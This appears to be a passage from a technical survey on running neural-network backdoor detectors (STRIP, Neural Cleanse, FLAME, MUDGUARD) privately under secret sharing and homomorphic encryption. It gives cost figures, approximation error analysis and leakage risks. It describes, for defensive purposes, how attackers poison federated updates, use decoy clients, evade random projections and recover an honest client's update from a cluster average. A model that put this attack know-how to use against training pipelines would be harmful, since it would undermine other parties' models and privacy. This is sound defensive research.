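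### Approximating functions

Additions and multiplications are not enough for most of the formulas in the four detectors. The servers approximate the other functions, usually with one of these methods:

| Function | Approximation | Where a detector needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/a | Repeat y ← y·(2 − a·y) | Softmax in STRIP; cluster centres in activation clustering |
| 1/√a | Repeat y ← y·(3 − a·y²)/2 | Length of v in spectral signatures; cosine similarity |
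| eˣ | (1 + x/n)ⁿ for a large n | Softmax |
| log a | A power of two, plus a polynomial or table | Entropy in STRIP; loss in Neural Cleanse |

The first two rows use Newton's method. To find 1/a for a = 4 from a starting guess of 0.1, the servers get 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each repetition squares the relative error, so the result improves quickly once it is close. But a starting guess of 0.6 leads to −0.24, then −0.71, and the results keep moving further from 1/4. The guess has to lie between 0 and 2/a, and a is hidden from the servers, so they need a public range for it. Goldschmidt's method multiplies the numerator and denominator of a fraction by the same factors until the denominator is close to 1. It has the same limitation, but its two multiplications per step can run in parallel.

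The range is a practical problem in *HE-OFT*, where the server divides by the encrypted number of examples in each class. Kanpak and colleagues designed the division for classes that hold more than 1/64 (about 1.6%) of all examples, but in two of their datasets a typical class holds only 1.0% or 1.3%. They suggest rescaling the numbers or widening the range, which adds multiplicative depth. Activation clustering would have the same problem, because it divides by the size of each cluster and the poisoned cluster may be very small.

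For the exponential, the servers choose n as a power of two and square repeatedly. With n = 256, eight squarings give 0.0064 for e⁻⁵, about 5% below the true 0.0067. Larger values of n reduce this error but take more rounds. For logarithms, the servers can convert the number into bits to find its highest 1. They can then write 0.1 as 2⁻⁴·1.6, so log₂ 0.1 is −4 plus log₂ 1.6, and they need a table or polynomial only for numbers between 1 and 2. Xie and colleagues use the same idea for other functions, because the usual approximations are accurate only for the moderate values that occur in ordinary prediction, and training produces much larger and smaller ones.

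Errors from one layer of a network carry over to the next. Pang and colleagues prove that a linear layer multiplies the error by at most the norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If ten layers in a row each have a norm of 2, an error could grow up to 1,024-fold.

### Can the servers avoid these functions?

Spectral signatures rank examples by their projection onto v. The length of v doesn't affect the ranking, but the servers still need to normalise v during the search for it, which takes a square root and a division. Without normalisation, each step of the search multiplies the length of v by up to the square of the top singular value. For the poisoned class with a singular value of 1,884, this is a factor of up to 3.5 million, and with 16 fractional bits, v would overflow in the second step.

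The servers have to normalise v every few steps. Dividing by a fixed four million at each step would prevent the overflow, but in the clean class with a singular value of 1,194, it would also shrink v to about 36% of its length each time. After ten steps, v's length would be 0.00003, or about two units in the last bit, and v would be mostly rounding error.

A test of cosine similarity is easier to rewrite. Some defences for federated learning measure whether two clients' updates a and b point in the same direction, and check whether

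a·b > t·|a|·|b|

for a public threshold t. Here a·b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The lengths |a| and |b| contain square roots, which disappear if the servers square both sides. But squaring removes the signs, so the new test needs an extra condition if neither update is zero:

- If t is zero or positive, the original test holds exactly when a·b > 0 and (a·b)² > t²·|a|²·|b|².
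- If t is negative, it holds exactly when a·b ≥ 0 or (a·b)² < t²·|a|²·|b|².

For example, let t = 0.9 and a = (3, 4). For b = (4, 3), a·b is 24 and its square is 576, which is greater than 0.81·25·25 = 506.25, so the updates are similar. For b = (−4, −3), which points in nearly the opposite direction, a·b is −24 and its square is also 576, so only the sign of a·b shows that the updates are not similar.

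The rewritten test takes two comparisons instead of one and produces larger numbers. If both updates have length 100, |a|²·|b|² is 100 million, and local truncation of this product fails almost 5% of the time. With lengths of 1,000, the product overflows. The servers can first divide all updates by a public constant, which scales both sides of the test by the same factor.

Designers can also replace a whole algorithm with a simpler one, for example by clustering with DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN. The new detector may then give different verdicts even with exact arithmetic.

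### Thresholds in CKKS

Under secret sharing, the final comparison is exact, so only the score contains errors. With CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for real numbers, the comparison is approximate too. Every CKKS operation adds a little noise, but this is usually manageable. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives a formula in which each doubling of the factor that scales the numbers before encryption adds one bit of precision. The bigger problem is that CKKS has to use a polynomial to approximate the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

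The standard solution applies a small polynomial again and again. A simple choice is

p(y) = (3y − y³)/2

which moves positive numbers below 1 towards 1 and negative numbers above −1 towards −1. Suppose that a detector's scores lie between 0 and 4 and the threshold is 2. The server subtracts 2 from the score and halves the result, so a score of 2.5 becomes 0.25. Repeatedly applying p gives 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 0.9996. The server then adds 1 and halves again to get a verdict of 0.9998, which is close enough to 1.

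A score of 2.01 becomes 0.005. Near zero, each application of p multiplies a number by about 1.5, so six applications raise 0.005 to only 0.057. The resulting verdict is 0.53, which is neither "accept" nor "reject". The table shows how many applications are needed to bring the sign to at least 0.999. Each application uses two levels of multiplicative depth. The last column assumes that a fresh ciphertext allows ten levels and that each bootstrapping restores ten.

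| Distance from the threshold | Applications of p | Levels | Bootstrappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 44 | 4 |

The designer chooses a band around the threshold in which the verdict may be meaningless, and making the band ten times narrower adds about 12 levels of depth. Most of the depth is used to move numbers away from zero. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) states that, for a polynomial of this kind, once a number is between ½ and 3/2, the depth needed for q correct bits grows only with the logarithm of q.

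Better polynomials need fewer levels for the same band. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024) describes applying two polynomials, g and f, one after the other, but its own design uses single high-degree polynomials. A polynomial of degree d takes about log₂ d levels and on the order of √d multiplications. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) uses sequences of polynomials that minimise the depth for a given band. All of these methods exclude a band around zero.

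In *HE-OFT*, the server finds the class with the highest score by comparing encrypted scores using sign polynomials. With a well-chosen band, the error was 0.000073, while the smallest gap between the two best scores in real queries was 0.0068, about 90 times larger. All 32 encrypted answers that Kanpak and colleagues checked matched the plaintext answers. However, a query took between 443 and 1,713 seconds on one processor core. Kanpak and colleagues project 56 to 255 seconds if a GPU does the bootstrapping, which restores the levels, so bootstrapping must account for most of the time.

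Bootstrapping is getting faster. *TUTTI* (2026) reports a parallel version for CKKS that takes less than 3 milliseconds on a CPU. But some fast methods only suit small amounts of data. The work in *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) grows in proportion to the number of values in the ciphertext, while the original method's work grows only with the logarithm of that number. The roots-of-unity method could speed up a single verdict, but the original remains more efficient for thousands of activations.

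The band matters less for ReLU, which a server can compute as x·(1 + sign(x))/2. If x is close to zero, a wrong sign makes little difference because the sign is multiplied by x.

Scores outside the expected range are more dangerous. A score of 10 becomes 4 after the server subtracts 2 and halves the result. Applying p repeatedly then gives −26 and 8,749, and decryption eventually returns a meaningless value. Unlike entropy, the outlier scores in spectral signatures have no natural maximum, and the server can't cap them because that would take another comparison.

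### Exact tables in TFHE

TFHE, another homomorphic scheme, avoids the band by working with small integers. According to *Leuvenshtein* (2025), which uses TFHE to compare strings, a ciphertext typically holds 1 to 4 bits. During bootstrapping, the server can apply any lookup table to the encrypted number without extra computation. The table's entries are the coefficients of a polynomial, which the server rotates by the encrypted number to bring the matching entry to the front. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains that changing the coefficients changes the function but not the noise.

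For a threshold test, the table contains 0 for every number below the threshold and 1 for the others. With 4 bits, scores from 0 to 4 fall into 16 steps of 0.25. A score of 1.99 falls into step 7 and a score of 2.01 into step 8, which covers 2.00 to 2.25, so the table can separate them. It can't separate 2.01 from 2.20, so a threshold of 2.1 would not work. Steps of 0.01 need nine bits, and the server then has to spread each score over several ciphertexts and combine several tables.

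The score also has to stay within its range. TFHE normally reserves an extra bit that must be 0. If a sum overflows into this bit, the lookup returns the negative of the entry for the remaining bits.

In both schemes, only the key holder can read the verdict and act on it. If a malware writer submits an encrypted program to a classifier, the writer holds the key, so the provider never sees the warning. The server can still multiply the prediction by the encrypted verdict, so that the client receives zero for a rejected input. This hides the prediction completely with TFHE, but with CKKS a verdict of 0.53 would give the client about half of each score, which is enough to see which class scored highest.

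### How often verdicts flip

Suppose the comparison is exact, but the score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01 across inputs. A detector with a threshold of 2 then misses 16% of inputs whose true score is 2.01, 2.3% of those at 2.02, and almost none at 2.05.

The number of flipped verdicts depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 test of STRIP, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold was 0.28. With the same error of 0.01, the verdict would flip for about eight in 10,000 clean inputs. About half of these would be new false alarms, compared with roughly 100 in plaintext.

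An error that shifts every input's entropy in the same direction does more damage. If all entropies came out 0.05 too low, the false-alarm rate would rise from about 1% to 1.6%. Such errors are plausible because Pang and colleagues found that the MPC version of an image classifier was typically less confident than the original. Lower confidence raises the entropy, which could push triggered inputs over the threshold. The hospitals can largely avoid this by setting the threshold from entropies computed under the same protocol, so that the error shifts both the threshold and the entropies compared with it.

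If the hospitals know a limit on the error, they can also move the threshold. Suppose no score is off by more than 0.02. A threshold of 1.98 then catches every input with a true score above 2, but it may also reject some inputs with true scores between 1.96 and 2. *PRAG* (2026), a system for searching encrypted documents, uses a similar margin for rankings. It guarantees the order of two documents only if their true scores differ by more than an amount that depends on the noise and the approximation error.

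### What tests have found

Pang and colleagues looked for inputs that a model classifies correctly in plaintext but incorrectly under MPC. They tested three small networks in each of three frameworks: CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and PySyft. Depending on the framework, between 18 and 41 of 2,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits got different labels under MPC than in plaintext. In CrypTen, the network's accuracy fell from 98.65% to 97.25%.

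They then changed ordinary inputs slightly and kept the changes that pushed the two versions further apart. Out of 135,000 changed inputs, 1,055 got different labels. The changes to the digits averaged about 0.002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person would hardly notice them.

Pang and colleagues removed many of these errors by using 16 fractional bits instead of 12 and improving the approximations in the 250 neurons that contributed most to the errors. Before these changes, an attack with 275,700 queries found 100 inputs that fooled the digit classifier in CrypTen, and 57 of them did not fool the plaintext version. Afterward, the same number of queries found 19 inputs that fooled the CrypTen version, and three of them did not fool the plaintext version. The changes added negligible computation.

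Homomorphic encryption can also change a model's predictions. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of frameworks and models in *Testing and Understanding Deviation Behaviors in FHE-hardened Machine Learning Models*. For up to 3.46% of ordinary inputs, the model gave the right label in plaintext but a wrong one under encryption. For one handwritten 4, the plaintext model gave class 4 a score of 2.95 and class 9 a score of 2.80. Under encryption, the scores were 2.75 and 2.89, so the model chose 9.

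When the encrypted and plaintext models disagreed, the encrypted model nearly always chose the class that came second in plaintext. A small gap between the top two scores is therefore a good warning sign, and it can be measured with the fast plaintext model alone, whereas an encrypted prediction can take half a minute. On a credit dataset, two of the frameworks produced the same number of deviations, 367 out of 10,617. Both approximate activation functions with polynomials, which suggests that the approximation caused these errors rather than random noise.

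These studies measured changes in predicted labels and did not test backdoor detectors. Pang and colleagues leave detecting backdoors in MPC models to future work. The results are probably less worrying for STRIP than they look, because a model usually classifies inputs with a strong trigger very confidently, and such predictions rarely flip. Neural Cleanse could be more sensitive, because its search adjusts λ according to whether the trigger's success rate reaches 99%, and some of the deviation rates in these tests exceed the remaining 1%. But the search runs on the protected model, so it adapts to that model's errors.

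Some wrong results come from programming errors. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) found 21 bugs, 16 of which gave incorrect results without an error message. Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues warn of similar bugs in compilers that translate ordinary programs into MPC protocols.

The hospitals can look for all of these errors by running the detector on public models, once in plaintext and once under the protocol, and comparing both scores and verdicts. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to check MPC code written by language models. The test has to use the same software and settings as the real run, because *The Phantom Menace in Crypto-Based PET-Hardened Deep Learning Models* (Peng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that settings alone can make a protected model misbehave in ways an audit of the plaintext model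 misses.

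## What have implementations of private backdoor detection cost?

The running times given so far for complete detectors, such as 58 minutes for a trigger search on AlexNet, are estimates that combine measurements of individual parts. Researchers have measured whole detectors under MPC mainly in federated learning, where the detector compares the clients' updates without running the model. Such measurements are much harder to find for detectors that examine a finished, secret-shared model.

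### Detectors for a whole model

*MP-BADNet* (2021) claims to be the first work on the twenty hospitals' problem, in which several participants have trained a neural network under MPC and want to know whether it contains a backdoor before they use it. Its protocol detects and identifies backdoors while keeping the training data and the model hidden. In *MP-BADNet+*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) added a protocol that mitigates a backdoor once it is detected. They also proved both protocols secure by comparing them with an imagined setting where an incorruptible third party does the computation.

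Such a proof covers what the parties can learn from one another, but not how many backdoors the detector misses or how long it takes. The abstracts of both papers describe the protocols as effective but don't report the running time, traffic, model size, number of servers or underlying detector. If the detector searches for triggers, the earlier estimates are the best available guide. Mitigation would take additional time. A common method is to train the model further on images that carry the recovered trigger and the correct label. Training on 5,000 such images would take 29 minutes on a fast local network at the 0.35 seconds per image that Jiang measured for AlexNet.

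There are few direct successors. GuardianMPC, by Hashemi, Forte and Ganji (2025), comes close. It runs neural networks in garbled circuits on FPGAs (reconfigurable chips) and is designed to protect private predictions against a malicious party who manipulates a pre-trained model's weights or inserts a backdoor into its architecture. Because this is a defence against tampering, if one of the hospitals had poisoned its scans before training, the others would still need a detector.

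### How FLAME treats the clients' updates

Most of the measured overheads come from versions of one defence, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021). It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious but doesn't restrict how they attack. In each training round, the n clients start from the global model G and return local models W₁ to Wₙ. The server then filters these models, limits their influence and adds noise.

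The filter looks at directions. For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine distance

cᵢⱼ = 1 − (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) ÷ (|Wᵢ|·|Wⱼ|)

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Attackers often multiply their update by a large factor so that it outweighs the others, but this doesn't change its direction. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and the server discards everyone outside it.

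K-means would be simpler, but it splits clean data too, so discarding the smaller cluster would remove honest clients even when nobody attacks. Attackers can also exploit its fixed number of clusters. If one group of malicious clients sends backdoored models and another sends random models as decoys, k-means may put the decoys in one cluster and the backdoored models in the other with the honest ones.

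The server then clips the remaining clients' changes to the model. It measures the distance eᵢ from each local model to G and takes the median S of all n distances, including those of the discarded clients. If a remaining client's eᵢ is larger than S, the server multiplies that client's change by S/eᵢ. With distances of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 9.0, S is 2.1, so the server shrinks the fourth client's change to 91% of its size and the fifth's to 23%. Because most clients are honest, the median always lies within the range of the honest distances.

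A fixed limit works badly because honest updates shrink as training progresses. In a test on network traffic from household devices, a limit of 0.5 removed the backdoor but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to zero. With a limit of 10, the backdoor always worked when at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned.

Finally, the server averages the remaining models and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of λ·S to every parameter. Nguyen and colleagues derive λ from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record can affect a result:

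λ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ. FLAME uses this to derive a theorem that enough noise makes the model free of backdoors. But it proves how the noise an update requires depends on the update's direction and size only for linear models, and it sets ε to 3,705 for image classifiers. A factor of e³⁷⁰⁵ is no practical limit, so the evidence for FLAME comes from its experiments.

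In those experiments, the filter was often not enough. Nguyen and colleagues had 80 of 200 clients each poison a different share of their data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated them from the honest clients. The backdoor worked 100% of the time with the filter alone and never with all three steps.

The filter also rejects many honest clients. In a test with a text model trained on Reddit posts, it let no poisoned model through, but only 22.2% of the models it rejected were poisoned. It could reject a hospital whose patients are unusual, so a rejection does not show that a client has cheated.

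### Replacing HDBSCAN

The original version of FLAME lets the server read every update. Nguyen and colleagues also built a private version, in which each client splits its update into additive shares for two servers that must not collude. The servers run FLAME on the shares using ABY, which combines secret sharing with garbled circuits.

HDBSCAN is awkward to run on secret data. It first links all the models into a minimum spanning tree, which has the smallest possible total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard method for this, adds one link at a time, and each choice depends on the previous ones. For 100 clients, it must find the smallest of up to 100 secret distances 99 times. Using a knockout tournament each time, with seven levels and nine communication rounds per level, this takes about 6,200 rounds. HDBSCAN then turns the tree into a hierarchy of clusters and selects one by density.

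Nguyen and colleagues use its simpler predecessor, DBSCAN, which needs no tree. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) also use DBSCAN under two-party computation in *FLVoogd*, another federated system. DBSCAN uses a fixed radius and a minimum count. A model is a core point if at least that many models, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points near each other form a cluster, and any other model within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster.

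Suppose five hospitals have the cosine distances below, the radius is 0.25 and the minimum is three, which is more than half.

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | Within 0.25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3 | Core point |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | Core point |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 | Core point |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 | Joins through C |
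| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | Rejected |

The servers can compare all the distances with the radius at once, add up the resulting secret bits, and compare all the sums with three at once. Each core point has more than half of the models within its radius, so any two core points share a neighbour, and the servers can treat all core points as one group. They need one more batch of multiplications and comparisons to find the models that join through a core point. With the eight-round comparison, this takes about 25 rounds, however many clients there are.

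However, the parties have to choose the radius, which HDBSCAN determines from the data. Private FLAME finds it with a binary search. Ten steps would narrow the range from 2 to 0.002 and bring the total to about 250 rounds. At a latency of 50 milliseconds, that is 12.5 seconds of waiting, compared with more than five minutes for the spanning tree. At 0.2 milliseconds, the tree's rounds would take only 1.2 seconds. This count ignores traffic and the rest of HDBSCAN, but it suggests that the substitution helps most when the servers are far apart.

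Nguyen and colleagues found that the change had a negligible effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, removed every poisoned model, while 13.8% of the models that HDBSCAN accepted were poisoned. The backdoor failed in both cases because clipping and noise counteracted the poisoned models that remained.

### Six hours per training round

Nguyen and colleagues ran private FLAME on two servers with a 10-gigabit connection and a round-trip time of 0.2 milliseconds. One training round with 100 clients and the Reddit model, which has about 20 million parameters, took the servers 22,081.65 seconds, or just over six hours. Private FLAME was up to three orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary version. It protects only against semi-honest servers.

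Private FLAME triples each client's traffic. In ordinary federated learning, a client sends one 32-bit number per parameter and receives another, for a total of 8 bytes. In private FLAME, it sends one 64-bit share to each of the two servers and receives one 64-bit number, for a total of 24 bytes. For 20 million parameters, traffic rises from 160 to 480 megabytes.

Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because federated learning often runs on mobile phones that are not always available, and the servers can compute while they wait for the phones. That argument is weaker for a small group of hospitals whose computers are always online. Training also takes many rounds, and at six hours each, 100 rounds would take 25 days.

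### The cost of each step

For a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov (2025) rebuilt FLAME with malicious security and measured each step separately. The implementation runs the SPDZ2k protocol between two servers, using the MPC framework MP-SPDZ, and clusters with DBSCAN. Both servers ran on one eight-core workstation, and software limited their connection to 10 gigabits per second with a round-trip time of 1 millisecond.

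For 50 clients and a model with 100,000 parameters, the costs were as follows:

| Step | Time (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the clients' shares | 8.42 | 20.19 |
| Lengths of the updates | 1.44 | 81.43 |
| Cosine distances | 41.09 | 8,001.86 |
| DBSCAN | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Median length | 0.27 | 14.21 |
| Clipping | 0.86 | 160.05 |
| Averaging | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Preparing the noise | 2.61 | 5.76 |
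| Adding the noise | 0.11 | 4.80 |
| Reported total | 55.01 | 8,288.51 |

Computing the cosine distances takes up 75% of the time and 97% of the traffic. A variant that reveals the lengths and distances to the servers took 53.10 seconds, saving less than 4% of the time.

Generating the noise takes little computation because Yordanov avoids the logarithms and square roots in the usual formulas for normally distributed numbers. The servers add twelve uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtract 6. The result has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a nearly normal distribution, but it always lies between −6 and 6. It is an open question whether FLAME's theorem still holds for this noise. Yordanov measured only resource use and relied on Nguyen and colleagues for evidence that FLAME stops backdoors, so nobody has tested this version against an attack.

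The total also leaves out most of the preprocessing, because it includes the random numbers for the noise but not the multiplication triples. The cosine distances alone need 250 million triples, as the next calculation shows. Each triple contains three numbers, and in SPDZ2k with these settings, each server stores a 16-byte share of each number and a 16-byte share of its tag. That is 96 bytes per triple, or 24 gigabytes per server for one training round. Two servers producing the triples without a dealer would have to exchange considerably more data than that.

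The gap between 55 seconds and six hours seems to come mostly from the size of the task. The work in computing cosine distances grows with n²·k, where n is the number of clients and k the number of parameters. By this measure, Nguyen and colleagues' test was 800 times as large, and it took about 400 times as long. The comparison is rough, since the two systems differ in security, hardware and the preprocessing included in their timings.

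### Where the eight gigabytes come from

Yordanov's traffic for the cosine distances follows a simple formula, 32·n²·k bytes:

| Clients | Parameters | Formula (MB) | Measured (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62,006 | 31.75 | 31.76 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 320 | 320.08 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 960 | 960.08 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 2,880 | 2,880.67 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8,001.86 |

The factor k comes from the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The 32 bytes fit an ordinary Beaver multiplication, in which a server sends its shares of two masked numbers, at 16 bytes each. The factor n² is more surprising, because 50 clients form only 1,225 pairs but the traffic corresponds to 2,500 dot products. The program therefore seems to compute every distance twice, as cᵢⱼ and as cⱼᵢ, and also each client's distance from itself. Computing each pair once would reduce the traffic to 3,920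 megabytes.

A bigger saving comes from masking each vector only once. In the ordinary method, the servers mask a client's vector again for every dot product in which it appears. Instead, they could give each client i one random mask vector Aᵢ and open Dᵢ = Wᵢ − Aᵢ a single time. Then

Wᵢ·Wⱼ = Dᵢ·Dⱼ + Dᵢ·Aⱼ + Dⱼ·Aᵢ + Aᵢ·Aⱼ

The first term is public. The servers can compute their shares of the next two terms locally, because each is the product of a public vector and a shared one. They prepare the last term, a single number, in advance for each pair.

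For example, let W₁ = (3, 4) and W₂ = (4, 3), with masks A₁ = (1, 6) and A₂ = (5, 1). The servers open D₁ = (2, −2) and D₂ = (−1, 2). The four terms are −6, 8, 11 and 11, which add up to 24, the correct dot product.

Reusing a triple for different secrets reveals how they differ, but here each mask always hides the same vector. The servers open 50 vectors of 100,000 16-byte numbers, which takes 80 megabytes instead of 8,000. The preprocessing becomes more specialised, because the servers need shares of Aᵢ·Aⱼ for every pair. A dealer who knows all the masks can compute these products easily, but without a dealer, the servers have to compute them under MPC, which moves much of the work to the preprocessing instead of eliminating it.

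Three servers can also avoid this work if at most one of them is corrupt. Each secret x is split into x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and each server holds two of the three parts. The product of x and y then has nine terms, and for each term, at least one server holds both factors. The first server can compute x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and the other two can compute the remaining six terms. For a dot product, each server sums its results over all 100,000 entries, adds a random mask, and sends only one number.

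With semi-honest security, each server would send 1,225 numbers of 8 bytes each for all the pairs, or less than 10 kilobytes. Malicious security needs extra checks. The servers still have to multiply all the entries locally, but ordinary processors do this quickly.

Yordanov suggests other ways to reduce the work, such as comparing only some pairs of clients, only some layers of the model, or shorter versions of the updates. The last option suits MPC well. The servers can multiply every update by a public random matrix that turns 100,000 numbers into 1,000, and this step needs no communication because it is linear. Using the shorter updates would cut the traffic to a hundredth but introduce a typical error of about 0.03 in each cosine distance. The servers should choose the matrix only after the clients have submitted their updates, since an attacker who knew it in advance could design a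 malicious change that the matrix removes, hiding it from the comparison.

FLock, a 2025 system that Yordanov discusses, replaces cosine distance with Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. Hamming distance needs far less communication if the lists consist of bits, but a model's updates are not bits, and keeping only the sign of each number discards its size.

### Multiplications or comparisons

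A secret comparison takes more rounds than a multiplication, and comparisons make up most of the earlier estimates for STRIP and Neural Cleanse. In Yordanov's measurements, however, comparisons account for little of the traffic. DBSCAN used about 80 bytes for each of the 2,500 entries in the distance matrix, two and a half times the traffic of one multiplication, while the cosine distances required 100,000 multiplications per entry.

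This is because FLAME never runs the model, so it has no ReLUs to compute. It treats each model as a long list of numbers and reduces each pair of lists to a single distance before making any comparisons. How often a detector performs an operation therefore matters to a designer at least as much as how difficult the operation is.

The fast connection also makes comparisons look fast, because it keeps the waiting time between rounds short. Yordanov warns that protocols with many rounds would slow down at round-trip times of tens of milliseconds. DBSCAN and the median together took 0.32 seconds at a latency of 0.5 milliseconds. If all of that time was spent waiting, they would take roughly 32 seconds at 50 milliseconds. The next table compares this upper limit with the time needed to send the data for the cosine distances, assuming that each server sends the amount reported. The table leaves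 out local computation.

| Connection | Cosine distances, as measured | Cosine distances, each vector masked once | DBSCAN and median, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms | 6.4 s | 0.06 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 Gbit/s, 50 ms | 64 s | 0.6 s | 32 s |
| 100 Mbit/s, 50 ms | 640 s | 6.4 s | 32 s |

In the first row, sending the data for the cosine distances requires only 6.4 seconds, but the step took 41 seconds. The processors, which both servers shared, must have caused most of the delay. On slower connections, sending the data takes longer than the computation did, and the multiplications remain the bottleneck even when latency is high. The comparisons and sorting become the bottleneck only if the servers mask each vector once. A faster method for the median would therefore be worthwhile only if Yordanov's program were changed to do this.

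The choice of method matters more for the twenty hospitals, because an image classifier is much larger than the thesis's test model. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. With 20 clients, the formula gives 141 gigabytes of traffic per training round, which would take 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, or 31 hours over 100 rounds. If the servers masked each vector once, they would send 3.5 gigabytes per round, which would take 28 seconds.

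Another way to reduce running time is to check less. AlphaFL, which Yordanov built on, only limits the size of each update. With 40 clients, it took 8.76 seconds on the same machine, compared with 38.71 seconds for private FLAME.

### When most clients are malicious

FLAME fails once attackers make up more than half of the clients, because the largest cluster is then theirs. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) drops the assumption of an honest majority among the clients. Its servers also cluster the updates with DBSCAN under MPC, using a similarity measure that accounts for both direction and size. They then average each cluster separately and return the result only to the clients in it, without deciding which cluster is malicious. If the clustering is correct, the attackers train a separate model that the honest clients never receive.

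The servers have to meet a stricter condition, since MUDGUARD needs at least three and more than half of them must be honest. Malicious servers may deviate from the protocol, and clients can check the averages they receive with a hash function for which the hash of a sum can be computed from the hashes of its parts. In tests with images, targeted attacks such as backdoors succeeded at most 5% of the time, even when the attack was designed against MUDGUARD.

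For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Wang and colleagues report these costs per training round:

| System | Time (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 24 | 758 |
| MUDGUARD, first version | 95 | 16,331 |
| MUDGUARD, optimised | 48 | 5,909 |

The optimised version does part of the computation on shared bits and rewrites some of the polynomials. This removes about two thirds of the time and traffic that the first version adds to ordinary federated learning. The remaining overhead is 24 seconds and 5.2 gigabytes per round, so training takes twice as long as it would without protection.

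These figures are much lower than the earlier estimate for the same type of model with Yordanov's method, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. One likely reason is that the traffic, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues, is proportional to S·(d + n²) for S servers, n clients and d parameters. This formula adds the model size and the number of client pairs, whereas Yordanov's multiplies them. Dot products among servers with an honest majority have the same advantage.

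Returning a separate average to each cluster creates a new privacy risk. If the clustering wrongly groups one honest hospital with two attackers, the attackers receive the average of the three updates. They can multiply it by three and subtract their own two updates to recover the hospital's update, which the protocol was supposed to hide.

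## What does opening intermediate results reveal, and who can trust the verdict?

The attackers who recover a hospital's update from MUDGUARD's average use only that average, which the protocol reveals by design. A security proof covers everything except the values the parties agree to reveal, so the hospitals have to judge the risk of those values themselves. Revealing more is tempting because the servers can compute on public values at ordinary speed. Opening a stopping bit lets them end a loop on time, and opening the lengths of the updates lets them find the median without a secure sort.

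### The leaky version of FLAME

Yordanov measured how much time this saves. Besides the private version of FLAME, the thesis contains a leaky version, in which the servers open the length of every update and the cosine distance between every two updates. They then run the clustering, the median and the clipping factors in the clear, while the updates stay in shares. With 50 clients and 100,000 parameters, the two versions compare as follows:

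| Step | Private (s) | Leaky (s) | Private (MB) | Leaky (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the updates | 1.44 | 0.96 | 81.43 | 80.00 |
| Cosine distances | 41.09 | 40.71 | 8,001.86 | 8,000.09 |
| DBSCAN and median | 0.32 | 0.00 | 14.41 | 0.00 |
| Clipping | 0.86 | 0.13 | 160.05 | 0.00 |
| Adding the noise | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4.80 | 1.60 |
| Whole training round | 55.01 | 53.10 | 8,288.51 | 8,107.65 |

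Opening 50 lengths and 1,225 cosine distances saves only 1.9 seconds and 181 megabytes, or 3.5% of the time and 2.2% of the traffic. The savings are small because the servers must compute the distances before they can open them, and that step dominates both versions. Most of the saved traffic comes from clipping. In the private version, the servers multiply five million secret parameters by secret factors, which takes 32 bytes of traffic per parameter. When the factors are public, each server just multiplies its own shares by them. Yordanov concludes that the savings are not worth the loss of privacy.

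The leaky version could save more time when the servers are in distant cities. At a latency of 50 milliseconds, DBSCAN and the median could take up to 32 seconds in the private version, which the leaky version avoids. Computing the distances faster would also make the other steps a larger share of the running time. However, the method from the previous section, which masks each update only once, speeds up clipping too. The servers have already opened every masked update, so they only need to open 50 masked factors to compute the weighted sum of the updates. With suitable preprocessing, this cuts the online traffic for clipping from 160 megabytes to about a kilobyte without revealing anything.

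### From distances to geometry

The opened values contain more than they seem to. By rearranging the formula for the cosine distance, a server can calculate every inner product:

Wᵢ·Wⱼ = (1 − cᵢⱼ)·|Wᵢ|·|Wⱼ|

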